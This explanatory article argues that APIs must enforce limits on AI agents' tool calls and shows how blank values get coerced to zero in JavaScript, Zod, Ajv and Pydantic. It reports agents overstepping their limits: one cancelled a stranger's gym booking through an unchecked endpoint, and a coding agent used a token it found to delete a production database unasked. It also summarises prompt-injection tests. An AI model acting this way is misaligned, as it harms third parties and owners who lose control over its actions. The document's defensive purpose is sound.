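# APIs as trust boundaries for AI agents, and how blank or malformed inputs bypass safety limits

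## What happens when an AI agent calls an API

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, and the data each request may carry. For example, a weather service's API lets other software fetch forecasts, and a bank's may let a firm's accounting software move money. A request is a single message that instructs the program to do one thing, and each named item of data in it is called a field. A payment request might have one field for the payee and another for the amount. Requests are very often written in JSON, a text format that represents data as pairs of names and values.

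A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a request may contain, with their types and ranges. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting AI models to other software, includes an example schema for a tool that adds two numbers. The schema lists two required fields, `a` and `b`, both of type "number". A program can use it to detect that a request without `b` is incomplete, without a programmer having to check.

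### Models, harnesses and tool calls

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when other software runs it in a loop that lets it request actions and receive their results. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for agents, describes a loop in which the model receives a task, reasons about it, requests an action such as reading a file or calling an API, observes the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task.

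The harness is the software around the model that passes on its requests and returns the results. After reading the source code of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Harness Engineering* that "an agent is a model plus a harness". The smallest harness in their collection has about 100 lines of code and consists of little more than a loop, one tool for running commands, and limits on cost and number of steps. The largest have around a million lines.

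Barbaste and colleagues trace the term "harness engineering" to February 2026, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what a developer puts together before the model runs, such as its standing instructions and list of tools, and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Towards Portable Specification* drops this distinction because harnesses keep rebuilding the scaffold's contents while they run. An evaluation harness is different because it surrounds a whole agent in order to test it.

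A tool is an operation that a developer offers to the model, with a name, a description and a schema. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, and it contains the tool's name and arguments (the values for its fields). OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the example of a tool that issues refunds for lost orders. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own, and that for a developer's own tools it receives only the schema and any result that comes back. A model with access to a payment tool therefore sees the tool's name, description and fields, but not the code behind it.

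Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers publish tools to agents and receive their calls. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026), and in July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles. The host is the application in which the agent runs, and it holds the full conversation. The host contains clients, each connected to exactly one server. The server offers the tools and receives only the context it needs. So a server that handles payments may receive a payee and an amount, but not the invoice they came from or the instruction the agent was given.

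### One call, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has an invoice for 40 dollars to pay. The harness has already sent the model three things: the task, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. The model then writes something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Hill Stationery",
    "amount": 40
  }
}
```

At this point the call is only text. OpenAI's models return the arguments as a JSON string, which the developer's code must parse. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the output follow the schema, and describes adherence without it as "best effort". The model controls the data at this stage, but everyone who wrote part of its input has some influence on its output, including the firm's owner, who wrote the instructions, and the stationer, who wrote the invoice.

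The harness then parses the text into data that a program can work with, so that the characters "4" and "0" become the number 40. It looks up the tool by name and sends the arguments on. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client inside the host sends them to the server in a request to call the tool. Before sending them, the harness may stop and ask a person for approval. MCP recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Whoever operates the harness controls the data during this step and could alter or block it, although the values are still the ones the model wrote.

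Next, the data may go through validation, where a validator checks that each value has the required type, form and range, and rejects any that doesn't. The validator or another part of the same code may also perform type coercion, which is the automatic conversion of a value from one type to another. For example, a program that expects a number may receive the text "40" and silently convert it to the number 40. The rules for coercion differ between programming languages and libraries. Developers may put validators in the harness, in an MCP server, at the entrance to the API, or in several of these places. Whoever operates the validator controls the data while it is there, and if coercion has taken place, the value that leaves is no longer exactly what the model wrote. MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and has done so since at least the November 2024 version (Model Context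 Protocol, 2024).

The request then reaches the API, which applies its own rules. It looks up the account and compares the request with the account's stored settings. One of those settings may be a cap, a safety limit expressed as a maximum, such as the largest payment allowed. The model supplies the amount through the harness, while the account owner sets the cap and the API's operator stores it. If the request passes, money moves from one account to another.

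The effect of an API call is separate from what the agent writes about it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a payment, the record that counts is the bank's ledger, which the agent can change only through further requests.

Finally, the API returns a result, which the harness passes to the model to read as text before it writes again. The result may be an error, and MCP distinguishes two kinds. Protocol errors are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors include API failures, out-of-range values and breaches of business rules, and clients should pass these to the model so that it can correct its call. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a flight booking in which the server rejects a departure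 date that is not in the future and returns the current date, and the model then calls again with a future date. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* reports that its model, Claude, will retry an invalid or incomplete call two or three times with corrections before giving up. A rejected call is therefore often followed by a slightly different one.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is the point where data passes from an untrusted party to one that must check the data before acting on it. For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the user's request, the developer's configured instructions and the user's private settings as trusted, and anything from the files the agent works on or the output of the commands it runs as untrusted. The model reads all of this together, so a tool call could come from either kind of text, and the paper treats every tool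 call as an untrusted request.

None of this requires an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that an agent may offer a refund it shouldn't because of a hallucination (something false that the model presents as fact), a misunderstanding or an ambiguous instruction. For the bookkeeping agent, the most important boundary is where the request enters the payment API, because the code there is the last to handle the request before money moves.

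Two other checks usually happen at about the same point. Authentication establishes who is calling, typically from a secret key or token sent with the request, and authorisation establishes what that caller may do. MCP's guidance on shopping baskets shows how authorisation goes beyond authentication. A server that creates a basket returns an identifier, which the agent sends with later calls. Where callers have to authenticate, the server should check on every call that the caller has a right to that basket, rather than accept the identifier alone as proof.

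A request can pass both checks and still be one that should not be granted. If the bookkeeping agent sends a request to pay 4,000 dollars, the key is genuine and the agent has permission to pay invoices, but neither check was designed to determine whether that amount is acceptable.

The line between authorisation and limits on values is not sharp. In CapScope, a scheme proposed by Bouras and colleagues, a permission pairs a kind of action with a condition on its arguments, such as writing only to files inside one folder, so "may pay up to 50 dollars" would itself be a permission. They tested the scheme in 300 runs on five Python repair tasks, with misleading instructions planted where the agent would read them. The planted action took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, against 33 to 47 of 75 under each of the three alternatives. Five tasks are too few for the exact rates to mean much,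 but the gap is large. CapScope achieved this by comparing each call with permissions stored outside the conversation, without needing to infer why the model had made the call. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction can still misuse a permission that the agent legitimately holds. For payments, it is easier to keep the terms separate, using "authorisation" for whether the agent may use the payment operation at all and "cap" for how large a payment may be.

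### A payment API with a 50-dollar cap

For example, a small firm might have a bookkeeping agent that pays invoices from an account holding 10,000 dollars. The owner has stored caps of 50 dollars per payment and 200 dollars per day with the payment API. A payment of exactly 50 dollars is within the per-payment cap. The agent's payment request has three fields.

| Field | Type | Required | Purpose |
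|---|---|---|---|
| `payee` | text | yes | who receives the money |
| `amount` | number, in dollars | yes | how much to pay |
| `cap` | number, in dollars | no | a lower limit for this payment only |

The optional field lets the agent set a stricter limit than the owner's standing rule. Suppose the owner mentions that the stationery order should not cost more than 30 dollars. The agent can include a `cap` of 30, and the API will refuse a payment of 40 that the stored cap would have allowed. The field is meant only to lower the limit, so a request that has a `cap` of 500 or omits the field should leave the limit at 50.

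The maximum that the API actually applies to a call, once it has combined the stored settings, the fields of the request and any defaults, is the effective cap. In this example it should be the smaller of the stored cap and the requested one:

effective cap = min(50, requested `cap`), or 50 if the request contains no `cap`.

The API should make a payment only if the amount is within the effective cap and the day's payments, including this one, total at most 200 dollars.

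Two invoices arrive on the same morning, one for 40 dollars and one for 4,000. The agent sends a request for each and leaves out the optional field. The API pays the first because it is below the 50-dollar cap on a single payment and within the 200-dollar daily allowance. That leaves 9,960 dollars in the account and 160 dollars of the allowance. The API rejects the second because it is over the single-payment cap, and returns an error to the model that the amount exceeds the limit.

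The account could easily have covered the larger invoice, so a check for sufficient funds would not have stopped it. The agent also could not get around the refusal quickly by splitting the bill, because paying 4,000 dollars under the daily cap would take about three weeks. If the invoice is genuine, the owner can pay it by hand or raise the stored cap.

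## Why the API has to enforce the limit

The owner of the bookkeeping agent stored the 50-dollar cap with the payment API, although easier places were available. One line in the agent's instructions would have stated the limit. So would a few lines of code in the harness, or a rule on the web page where the owner makes payments by hand. The case for the API has three premises:

1. A model's arguments are untrusted input. The model may have made a mistake, followed text that somebody else wrote, or gone further than the user asked.
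2. A limit in a prompt, a web page, a client library (code that a service supplies to make its API easier to call) or documentation does not bind a caller that reaches the API directly.
3. The API can check a call against stored balances and permissions.

If these claims are true, any limit that has to hold should be among the checks the API runs before it acts. A sentence in the prompt can still prevent many bad calls, and a check in the harness can catch mistakes early and with little effort, but neither should be the last check.

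### Arguments as untrusted input

Suppose the bookkeeping agent requests a payment of 4,000 dollars for an invoice of 40. It could have misread "40.00" and dropped the decimal point. The stationer, or someone who had broken into the stationer's email, could have put a sentence in the invoice asking for 4,000 dollars to settle the account. Or the agent could have ordered a hundred times as much stationery because the stationer offers a bulk discount. The API receives the same payee and amount in every case. It can't tell which of these happened, but it can enforce a cap without that information.

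These risks are plausible. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in MCP, warns that a model that invents a tool's parameters can end up sending sensitive data to a public log. The tests by Bouras and colleagues showed that planted text can steer an agent. In the gym case below, an agent went further than its user asked.

Microsoft already advises developers who use Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, to treat the arguments a model supplies as untrusted, like data that a user types into a web service. They should check that each argument has the expected type and is within set bounds, and compare it with acceptable values rather than try to filter out bad ones. The framework leaves these checks to developers. By default, it runs every tool without asking the user for approval, and it sets no rate limit on requests, because a reasonable limit depends on the application.

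The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, is stricter about servers, which receive the calls, than about clients. Servers must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients should set timeouts, keep logs and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. In technical standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason.

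Many MCP servers, though, are thin programs that turn a tool call into a request to somebody else's API. If only the server checks the amount, anyone with a key to the API can bypass the check by calling the API directly. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification also says the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles on developers.

The US National Security Agency quotes this concession in its guidance for organisations that adopt the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), and adds that many implementations omit authentication entirely. It advises developers to validate every tool call against a schema, expected ranges, and the context in which a program will process the data. The agency mentions missing fields as well as malformed ones, which is unusually specific for guidance at this level. This matters because many of the failures described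 in later sections begin with a missing field.

### Limits that a direct call avoids

A check only limits the calls that pass through it. Suppose the owner had put the 50-dollar cap somewhere other than the API. If the cap were in the prompt, it would be text that the model reads along with everything else, and it would work only as long as the model followed it. If it were on the web page, it would be code in the owner's browser that disables the "Pay" button above 50 dollars. That code would never run, because the agent sends its request without loading the page. A client library could refuse larger amounts, but an agent that can run commands can bypass the library by writing its own request. Documentation can't enforce the cap because it only describes what the API does, and the description may be wrong.

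All this assumes that the agent has a direct route to the API or can find one. An owner may overlook such a route because the harness offers the agent only a few safe tools. Two incidents from 2026 show how such routes appear.

### The gym waitlist

In April 2026 an Australian man called Andrew asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relays the ABC's report, the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place, as a test,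 and that Andrew was now third.

The early bookings illustrate the second premise. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the website displayed limits to members that the underlying system did not enforce. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that the agent reserved classes further ahead than the official interface allowed. The booking window would have stopped a member using the site, but it did not stop a program that sent its own requests.

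The cancellation involved a different fault, a missing permission check. When Andrew told the agent to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back. The API returned a 403 (forbidden) error when the agent tried to make a reservation or join a waitlist for another user. Only the cancel operation lacked the check. Gulf News gives the usual name for this kind of flaw, broken object level authorisation, which means that a system fails to verify whether a user may modify someone else's data. The website presumably offered members a cancel button only for their own bookings, which would explain why nobody had noticed the flaw.

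Accounts differ on what the agent did to the waitlist. IBTimes UK reports that it took first place for Andrew, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it removed someone from the class itself. But Tom's Hardware and The Next Web both quote the agent's message, in which it reported that Andrew moved from fourth to third, consistent with removing one person ahead of him. The order of events is harder to settle. The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before Andrew asked about the waitlist, and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* puts it after.

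The order matters for judging the agent. Florian Roth, a security researcher cited by The Next Web, argued that Andrew had in effect invited the hack by asking for something no legitimate feature could provide. The API would have accepted the cancellation either way, so the order matters much less for judging the API.

The technical details are uncertain because they come from the agent's own messages, and a language model can describe a flaw incorrectly. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Andrew has since deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report. Still, the pattern the agent described, with two operations refused and one allowed, is a familiar kind of bug.

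The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice about the case. ASD (2026) lists poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make agents more likely to act unexpectedly, and advises organisations with online services to consider that agents may find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. It recommends scanning software for vulnerabilities and "appropriate authentication processes". Authentication would not have been enough here, because the agent was acting for a genuine member. The gym's API needed to check whose booking it was about to cancel.

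One response has been to write better prompts. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now adds a line to each of his prompts telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. That is sensible for Barlow, but it does little for a gym that wants the limit enforced, because the gym can't control the agents, harnesses or prompts its members use.

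### The PocketOS deletion

The second incident is better documented because the API's operator has confirmed what happened. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. A single API call to Railway, the company that hosted the database, deleted both the database and the backups stored with it.

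Railway gave its side in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it apparently treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an API token on the user's machine and sent a request to delete a volume, the virtual disk that held the database. The token was valid, and the API carried out the request at once. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

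Railway had promoted the 48-hour grace period in an earlier post, in which Abdelwahab announced that it now covered volumes and contrasted it with tools that delete everything immediately. Customers could easily conclude that any deleted volume would get the grace period, when it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

People had run into the same gap. On 13 April 2026 a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the API, then asked on Railway's help forum whether the data was recoverable (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee also pointed out that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent. The documentation was accurate but had not prevented the loss. Nothing in the thread suggests that an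 agent was involved.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab reports that Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, because the old operation had made them look unavailable, and that it recovered the PocketOS database. The company promised to review the page where customers create tokens, since the token on the user's machine gave access to everything in the account although a narrower kind had been available.

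Although a 48-hour delay is not a cap, it limits what one request can do, and the change applied it to every caller. Abdelwahab is less convincing about Railway's own MCP server. He thinks its fixed set of tools prevents an agent from going rogue. At most, that is true of an agent with no other means of access. The PocketOS agent had found a key in a file, and a restricted set of tools would not have affected a request sent with that key.

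### Checks that need stored records

The third premise is that the API can make the necessary comparison. For a cap on single payments, it only has to compare two numbers, such as 4,000 and 50, which a harness could also do. A daily cap requires the total of all payments, which a single harness may not have. Suppose the owner runs two copies of the bookkeeping agent, one for stationery and one for travel, and each harness counts only its own payments. By the afternoon, each agent has paid out 120 dollars. Both counts are below the daily cap of 200 dollars, but together the agents have spent 240. The API handles the payments from both, so it can refuse the one that would take the total over the cap.

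Timing is another reason to enforce the limit in the API. After a harness checks that the balance is sufficient, another payment may go through before the harness sends its own. The API can be built to check the balance and make the payment as one operation, so that no other payment can go through in between.

In the gym case, the booking system held the relevant record, the name attached to each booking. The two operations that refused the agent evidently used that record or something like it. No check in the agent's own software could replace a check against that record, because the gym has no reason to rely on the agent's software.

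The premise holds only if somebody has recorded the fact in question. Abdelwahab observes that people understand the difference between "production" and "staging" (a copy for testing) even where the API treats them alike. If nothing in the stored data marks a volume as holding a live database, the API cannot treat a request to delete it with special care. It can likewise enforce a 50-dollar cap or a list of approved payees only if the owner has stored it.

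### Harmful calls within the limits

A 50-dollar cap does not stop a 40-dollar payment to a fraudster. The API has no copy of the invoice and cannot distinguish a real supplier from a fake one. More generally, *Systematization of Knowledge* argues that traditional firewalls cannot inspect a call's purpose and that safety filters on the model cannot detect what happens after a tool runs.

A cap should not be the only safeguard, but it does limit the loss. With no enforced cap, a single call could empty an account of 10,000 dollars. With a daily cap of 200 dollars, emptying the account would take 50 days, and an agent that pays the wrong people for a week costs the owner at most 1,400 dollars. The worst case is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices, so an owner who reads the bank statement every quarter should set a lower cap than one who reads it every week.

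Deletion is harder to limit because there is no amount to cap. The PocketOS agent needed only one request, and its token permitted it. A delay helps because the API does not have to determine whether the caller meant to delete the data, but data that someone wants gone then remains for two more days. Human approval is the other obvious safeguard. Microsoft suggests deciding which tools need it based on their side effects, the sensitivity of the data, whether the action is reversible and how much it affects. Approval depends on the person reading each request properly, which is less likely when there are fifty a day.

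### APIs that nobody can easily rewrite

Railway could change its API quickly because it owned the code. A bank with a twenty-year-old payment system may have lost the people who understood it, and other programs may depend on its exact behaviour. Railway had a mild version of this problem too. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had relied on the old rule, under which an authenticated request simply ran, and he calls the operation the agent used a legacy one.

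A firm that cannot change the API can put a gateway in front of it, a program that checks each call and forwards only those that pass. The gateway enforces the limit only if every call has to go through it, so it must hold the only key to the old API, and the network must block connections to that API from anywhere else. If there is a copy of the key in a file on a developer's laptop, the gateway is as easy to bypass as a client library.

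A gateway also has to be able to read the value it limits. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the body of the request, so that a gateway can authorise calls without reading the body, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. With only the name, a gateway can block `pay_invoice` but can't cap the amount paid. The specification also lets a server mark arguments to be copied into headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. This excludes the `amount` field in the payment example, which has the type "number". To cap payments, the gateway would have to read the body, or the API's owner would have to express amounts in whole cents. Because the client does the copying, a gateway that reads only the header relies on the client to copy the value correctly.

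NSA describes security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing, and expects only partial protection from them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such a proxy, requires every component to deny a call if an error occurs, which is the right behaviour for a program that stands in for the API's own checks. But a gateway has less information than the API it protects, unless it can access the ledger or keeps a reliable count of its own. A firm that can change its API therefore has a good reason to put the cap there.

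### Better models

The need for the API to enforce the limit may be temporary. If future models make fewer mistakes and respect the user's intentions, a limit in the prompt may be enough, and developers could avoid the work of building one into the API.

Little current evidence supports this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym case with a series of disclosures about agents that used hacking and deception in controlled tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs, or roughly one for every six, according to The Next Web. Tests like these may well put agents in situations that invite such actions, so the figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary use. According to A1.ro and Crane, both incidents involved Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane called Anthropic's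 flagship, so they cannot be attributed to a cheap or obsolete model.

"Better" is also ambiguous. A more careful model would try fewer improper calls, but a more capable one may be better at finding the calls that an API fails to check. A weaker agent might never have discovered that it could cancel a stranger's booking. Two incidents are too few to show whether care improves faster than capability.

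Even if only one payment request in 10,000 is seriously wrong, as optimists expect, an API that handles 1,000 of these requests a day from agents would receive a bad one about every ten days. The API's operator does not choose which models callers use, and some callers will keep using old models, or scripts with no model at all. The customer who deleted the wrong volume in April needed the 48-hour delay as much as PocketOS did.

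Better models would still help a great deal with what the API cannot check. A careful bookkeeping agent might notice that an invoice's bank details have changed since last month and ask the owner before paying. The API in the example would allow that payment if it was under 50 dollars.

### Who may raise the cap

An enforced cap is of little use if the agent can change it. Suppose the key that lets the bookkeeping agent make payments also lets it change the account's settings. The agent tries to pay the 4,000-dollar invoice and gets an over-limit error. It then raises the stored cap to 5,000 dollars and pays the invoice. The API enforces the cap correctly both times, but the agent still makes a payment that the original cap was meant to prevent. The agent can do this without meaning any harm, because raising the cap is a permitted way to clear the error and finish its task.

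So the power to raise a cap has to be somewhere the agent can't get to, even with what it finds on the machine where it runs. The PocketOS agent found its token on disk rather than receiving it from the harness. The token covered the whole account, so the agent gained all of the account's permissions. Alex Salazar told The Next Web that the thing taking an action should never authorise itself. His company, Arcade, sells an authorisation layer for agents, but the principle is sound. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale have studied the same problem in wallets that agents control.

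Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a user's confirmation, and the client then sends the call again with the answer attached. This works well when the client honestly shows the question to a person, but the answer reaches the server as data from the client and does not by itself prove that anyone saw the question. That may be acceptable for a payment within the cap, but the payment API should require the owner to log in separately, with a password or device that the agent cannot use, before changing the cap.

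## How software converts blank and malformed values

Enforcing a cap that the agent can't raise still requires the API to compare two numbers, and agents don't always send numbers. Suppose the agent means to pass on the owner's 30-dollar limit for the stationery order but leaves the optional `cap` field blank. Before the comparison, some code has to convert the blank to a number, replace it or reject it. That code is often in a library, and the developer who wrote the limit check may not know how it handles blanks.

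### Parsing, validation, coercion and defaulting

Software may do four different things to a value before the limit check. Parsing turns the text of the request into data. It loses very little. JSON has several ways to express a request without a useful cap, and they remain distinct after parsing:

```json
{"payee": "Hill Stationery", "amount": 40}
{"payee": "Hill Stationery", "amount": 40, "cap": null}
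{"payee": "Hill Stationery", "amount": 40, "cap": ""}
{"payee": "Hill Stationery", "amount": 40, "cap": 0}
```

The top request has no `cap` field. In the others, `cap` is null (an explicit marker for "no value"), an empty string (text with no characters) or the number zero.

Validation accepts or rejects a value without changing it. A validator that expects a number in `cap` accepts the zero and rejects both the null and the empty string. Coercion changes the value, and may turn the null, the empty string or both into a zero. Defaulting supplies a value where the request has none. In FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, a field with a default is optional, and the tool uses the default when the agent omits the field. The payment API similarly applies the stored cap of 50 to a request without a `cap`.

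The same library can often handle a blank in several of these ways, depending on its settings. Ajv, a JavaScript library that checks JSON data against a schema, is an example. Its *Modifying data during validation* describes an option that treats null and the empty string as missing and fills in the schema's default. With that option on and a default of 50, a null `cap` becomes 50. If coercion is on instead, it becomes 0.

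By default, Zod, a validation library for TypeScript (JavaScript with types), removes any field that the schema does not list, according to Zod's *Defining schemas*. If the agent misspells `cap` as `Cap`, Zod removes the 30-dollar limit before the API's own code runs, and the request looks as if the agent had never set one. Zod also has a stricter schema that raises an error for unknown fields, but the developer has to choose it.

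### The same eight values in different software

The tables below show how eight values are handled when a program requires a number or a boolean (a true-or-false value). The JavaScript and Python columns use the languages' built-in conversions. The Zod column follows Zod's documentation and the tests published with its code. The results for Pydantic, a Python validation library, follow its *Conversion Table*, which covers its default lax mode and its strict mode. The last column follows Ajv's *Type coercion rules*, with coercion switched on. "Error" means the software rejects the value, and NaN ("not a number") is a special numeric value that JavaScript produces when a conversion fails.

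**Converted to a number**

| Value | JavaScript `Number()` | Python `float()` | Zod, coercing | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict | Ajv, coercing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `""` (empty string) | 0 | error | 0 | error | error | unclear |
| `" "` (one space) | 0 | error | 0 | error | error | unclear |
| `null` | 0 | error | 0 | error | error | 0 |
| missing field | NaN | error | error | error | error | stays missing |
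| `"50"` | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | error | 50 |
| `"fifty"` | NaN | error | error | error | error | error |
| `"false"` | NaN | error | error | error | error | error |
| `[]` (empty list) | 0 | error | 0 | error | error | error |

**Converted to a boolean**

| Value | JavaScript `Boolean()` | Python `bool()` | Zod, coercing | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict | Ajv, coercing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
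| `""` (empty string) | false | false | false | error | error | error |
| `" "` (one space) | true | true | true | error | error | error |
| `null` | false | false | false | error | error | false |
| missing field | false | false | false | error | error | stays missing |
| `"50"` | true | true | true | error | error | error |
| `"fifty"` | true | true | true | error | error | error |
| `"false"` | true | true | true | false | error | false |
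| `[]` (empty list) | true | false | true | error | error | error |

For a missing field, the tables show how JavaScript converts `undefined` and how Python converts `None`, its version of null. Python code receives `None` if it looks up the field with the `get` method, and otherwise stops with an error. The Pydantic entries assume a required field with no default. Ajv converts only values that are present, so a missing field stays missing unless the schema requires it, in which case Ajv rejects the request. The two entries marked "Unclear" are for an empty string and a space in Ajv. Ajv converts a string to a number if it is a "valid number", but its rules don't specify whether either of these counts. Anyone who uses Ajv to enforce a limit should test both.

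The most important entry is the top left one, which shows that `Number("")` is 0 in JavaScript. The language converts empty text, or text with only spaces, to zero and other non-numeric text to NaN. Zod inherits this because its number coercion calls `Number()` on whatever it receives, a rule still listed in the documentation for the current version, Zod 4.6. Zod then rejects NaN, which makes it safer than plain JavaScript for a value like "fifty". It can't reject the blank, because by then the blank has become an ordinary zero. So a developer who tests the field with nonsense text will see an error and may conclude that the field is protected.

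None of the Python entries in the number table converts a blank to 0, which makes Python a safer starting point. But a programmer trying to avoid the errors can reintroduce the problem by writing `float(cap or 0)`, which replaces null and the empty string with zero before the conversion. A single space would still cause an error because Python treats it as true.

The row for `"false"` in the boolean table shows a different problem. JavaScript, Python and Zod's coercion all treat any non-empty text as true, including the word "false". If the payment API converted a field called `allow_over_cap` this way, an agent that sent the text "false" to block payments over the cap would allow them instead. Zod's documentation warns about this, and version 4 added a separate type, `stringbool`, that reads words such as "false", "no" and "off" as false and rejects anything it doesn't recognise. Pydantic's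 lax mode works in much the same way. The treatment of blanks also varies. For example, an empty list counts as true in JavaScript but false in Python.

Ajv's conversion rules deliberately differ from JavaScript's. One stated aim is to make conversions reversible, because Ajv may have to convert the same value more than once while it tries different parts of a schema. Ajv therefore turns null into 0 where a schema requires a number, and 0 into null where a schema requires null. This makes "no value" and "zero" interchangeable, even though they are the two meanings that are most important to distinguish in a limit.

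### Zeros that nobody typed

A range check that runs after conversion can't catch a blank that has become 0. If the schema requires `cap` to be a number from 0 to 50, the check rejects a cap of 500 but accepts a converted blank. Both "" and "0" convert to 0, and the check receives only the result, so it must treat a blank the same way as a zero that the agent typed. Ajv has this problem because it converts a value to the required type before applying the rest of the schema to it.

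The developer can avoid the problem in the `amount` field by requiring a value greater than 0, since nobody needs to make a payment of 0. A `cap` of 0 may be a legitimate instruction. The effective cap is the smaller of the two limits, so a requested cap of 0 blocks the payment, which an owner might want while investigating a suspicious supplier. A blank converted to 0 would then block a 40-dollar payment that the owner had wanted, which is annoying but safe. In an API that uses 0 to mean "unlimited", the same blank would remove the requested cap.

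Web developers ran into this problem before agents did. In a discussion titled *z.coerce.number() defaults empty strings to 0*, a Zod user building a web form complained that a box left empty came out as 0, and that the program then couldn't tell whether the person filling in the form had entered the zero. Another user, in *Parsing a numeric string*, found that marking the field as optional made no difference. "Optional" covers only a missing field, so Zod still converts an empty string to 0.

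The remedy is to handle the blank before the conversion. Conform, a library for web forms, does this with *coerceFormValue*, a function that prepares form values for Zod. It passes an empty string on as `undefined`, so a required field produces an error and an optional one counts as missing. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what a missing limit means.

Another approach is to report whether a conversion succeeded separately from its result. One of GitHub's own Go libraries does this with `ParseIntValue`, which returns the number together with an indication of whether there was one. The documentation recommends it where code "must detect missing vs zero". The library also has `ConvertToInt`, which returns 0 when it fails and is recommended for measurements read from logs. That is reasonable, since a missing measurement usually does little harm as a zero on a graph. Of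 the two, only `ParseIntValue` is suitable for a 50-dollar cap, because it reports failure.

### Why tools for agents convert values at all

Developers use coercion in tools for agents, despite the trouble it causes, mainly because valid-looking calls were failing. A user of GitHub's MCP server, yashhzd, reported in *Bug* that some clients, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, sent numbers as text. An agent that wanted to read pull request 5812 (a proposed change to some code) sent `"5812"` with quotation marks, and the server's schema check rejected it before the tool ran, with the message "Expected number, received string". The report lists seven places in the server's code with the same weakness, including the fields for issue numbers, discussion numbers and line numbers.

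The maintainers agreed in March 2026 to be less strict, though one of them pointed out that agents already receive the schema and that clients could convert the values themselves. The order of operations was a problem here too. The code that carried out the request could already turn text into a number, but the schema check ran first and rejected the call.

In October 2025, ketema (2025) proposed a similar change to another MCP server, whose fields include the number of each step in a model's reasoning. The proposal is much more careful than calling `Number()` on every input, because it would convert only text that is a valid number, such as "1", and leave everything else unchanged so that the existing check could reject it with a clear message.

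By default, FastMCP converts arguments that arrive as the wrong type. Its documentation says this is for compatibility with clients that send "10" for a whole number, and recommends the flexible mode for most uses. Since version 2.13.0, developers can switch to strict validation, which checks arguments against the exact schema before the tool runs. Even in flexible mode, a required numeric `cap` accepts "30" but rejects an empty string, a space and null, because FastMCP relies on Pydantic for the conversion. A Zod-based server that coerces numbers is also lenient, but it accepts all four values and turns the last three into 0.

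These reports all concern numbers in quotation marks. The blanks in the Zod discussions came from web forms, where an untouched box often arrives as an empty string. An agent can also send an empty string when it has no value for a tool's optional field. Quoted numbers and empty strings need different treatment, because only a quoted number such as "5812" contains the information the API needs.

### The dispute over forgiving input

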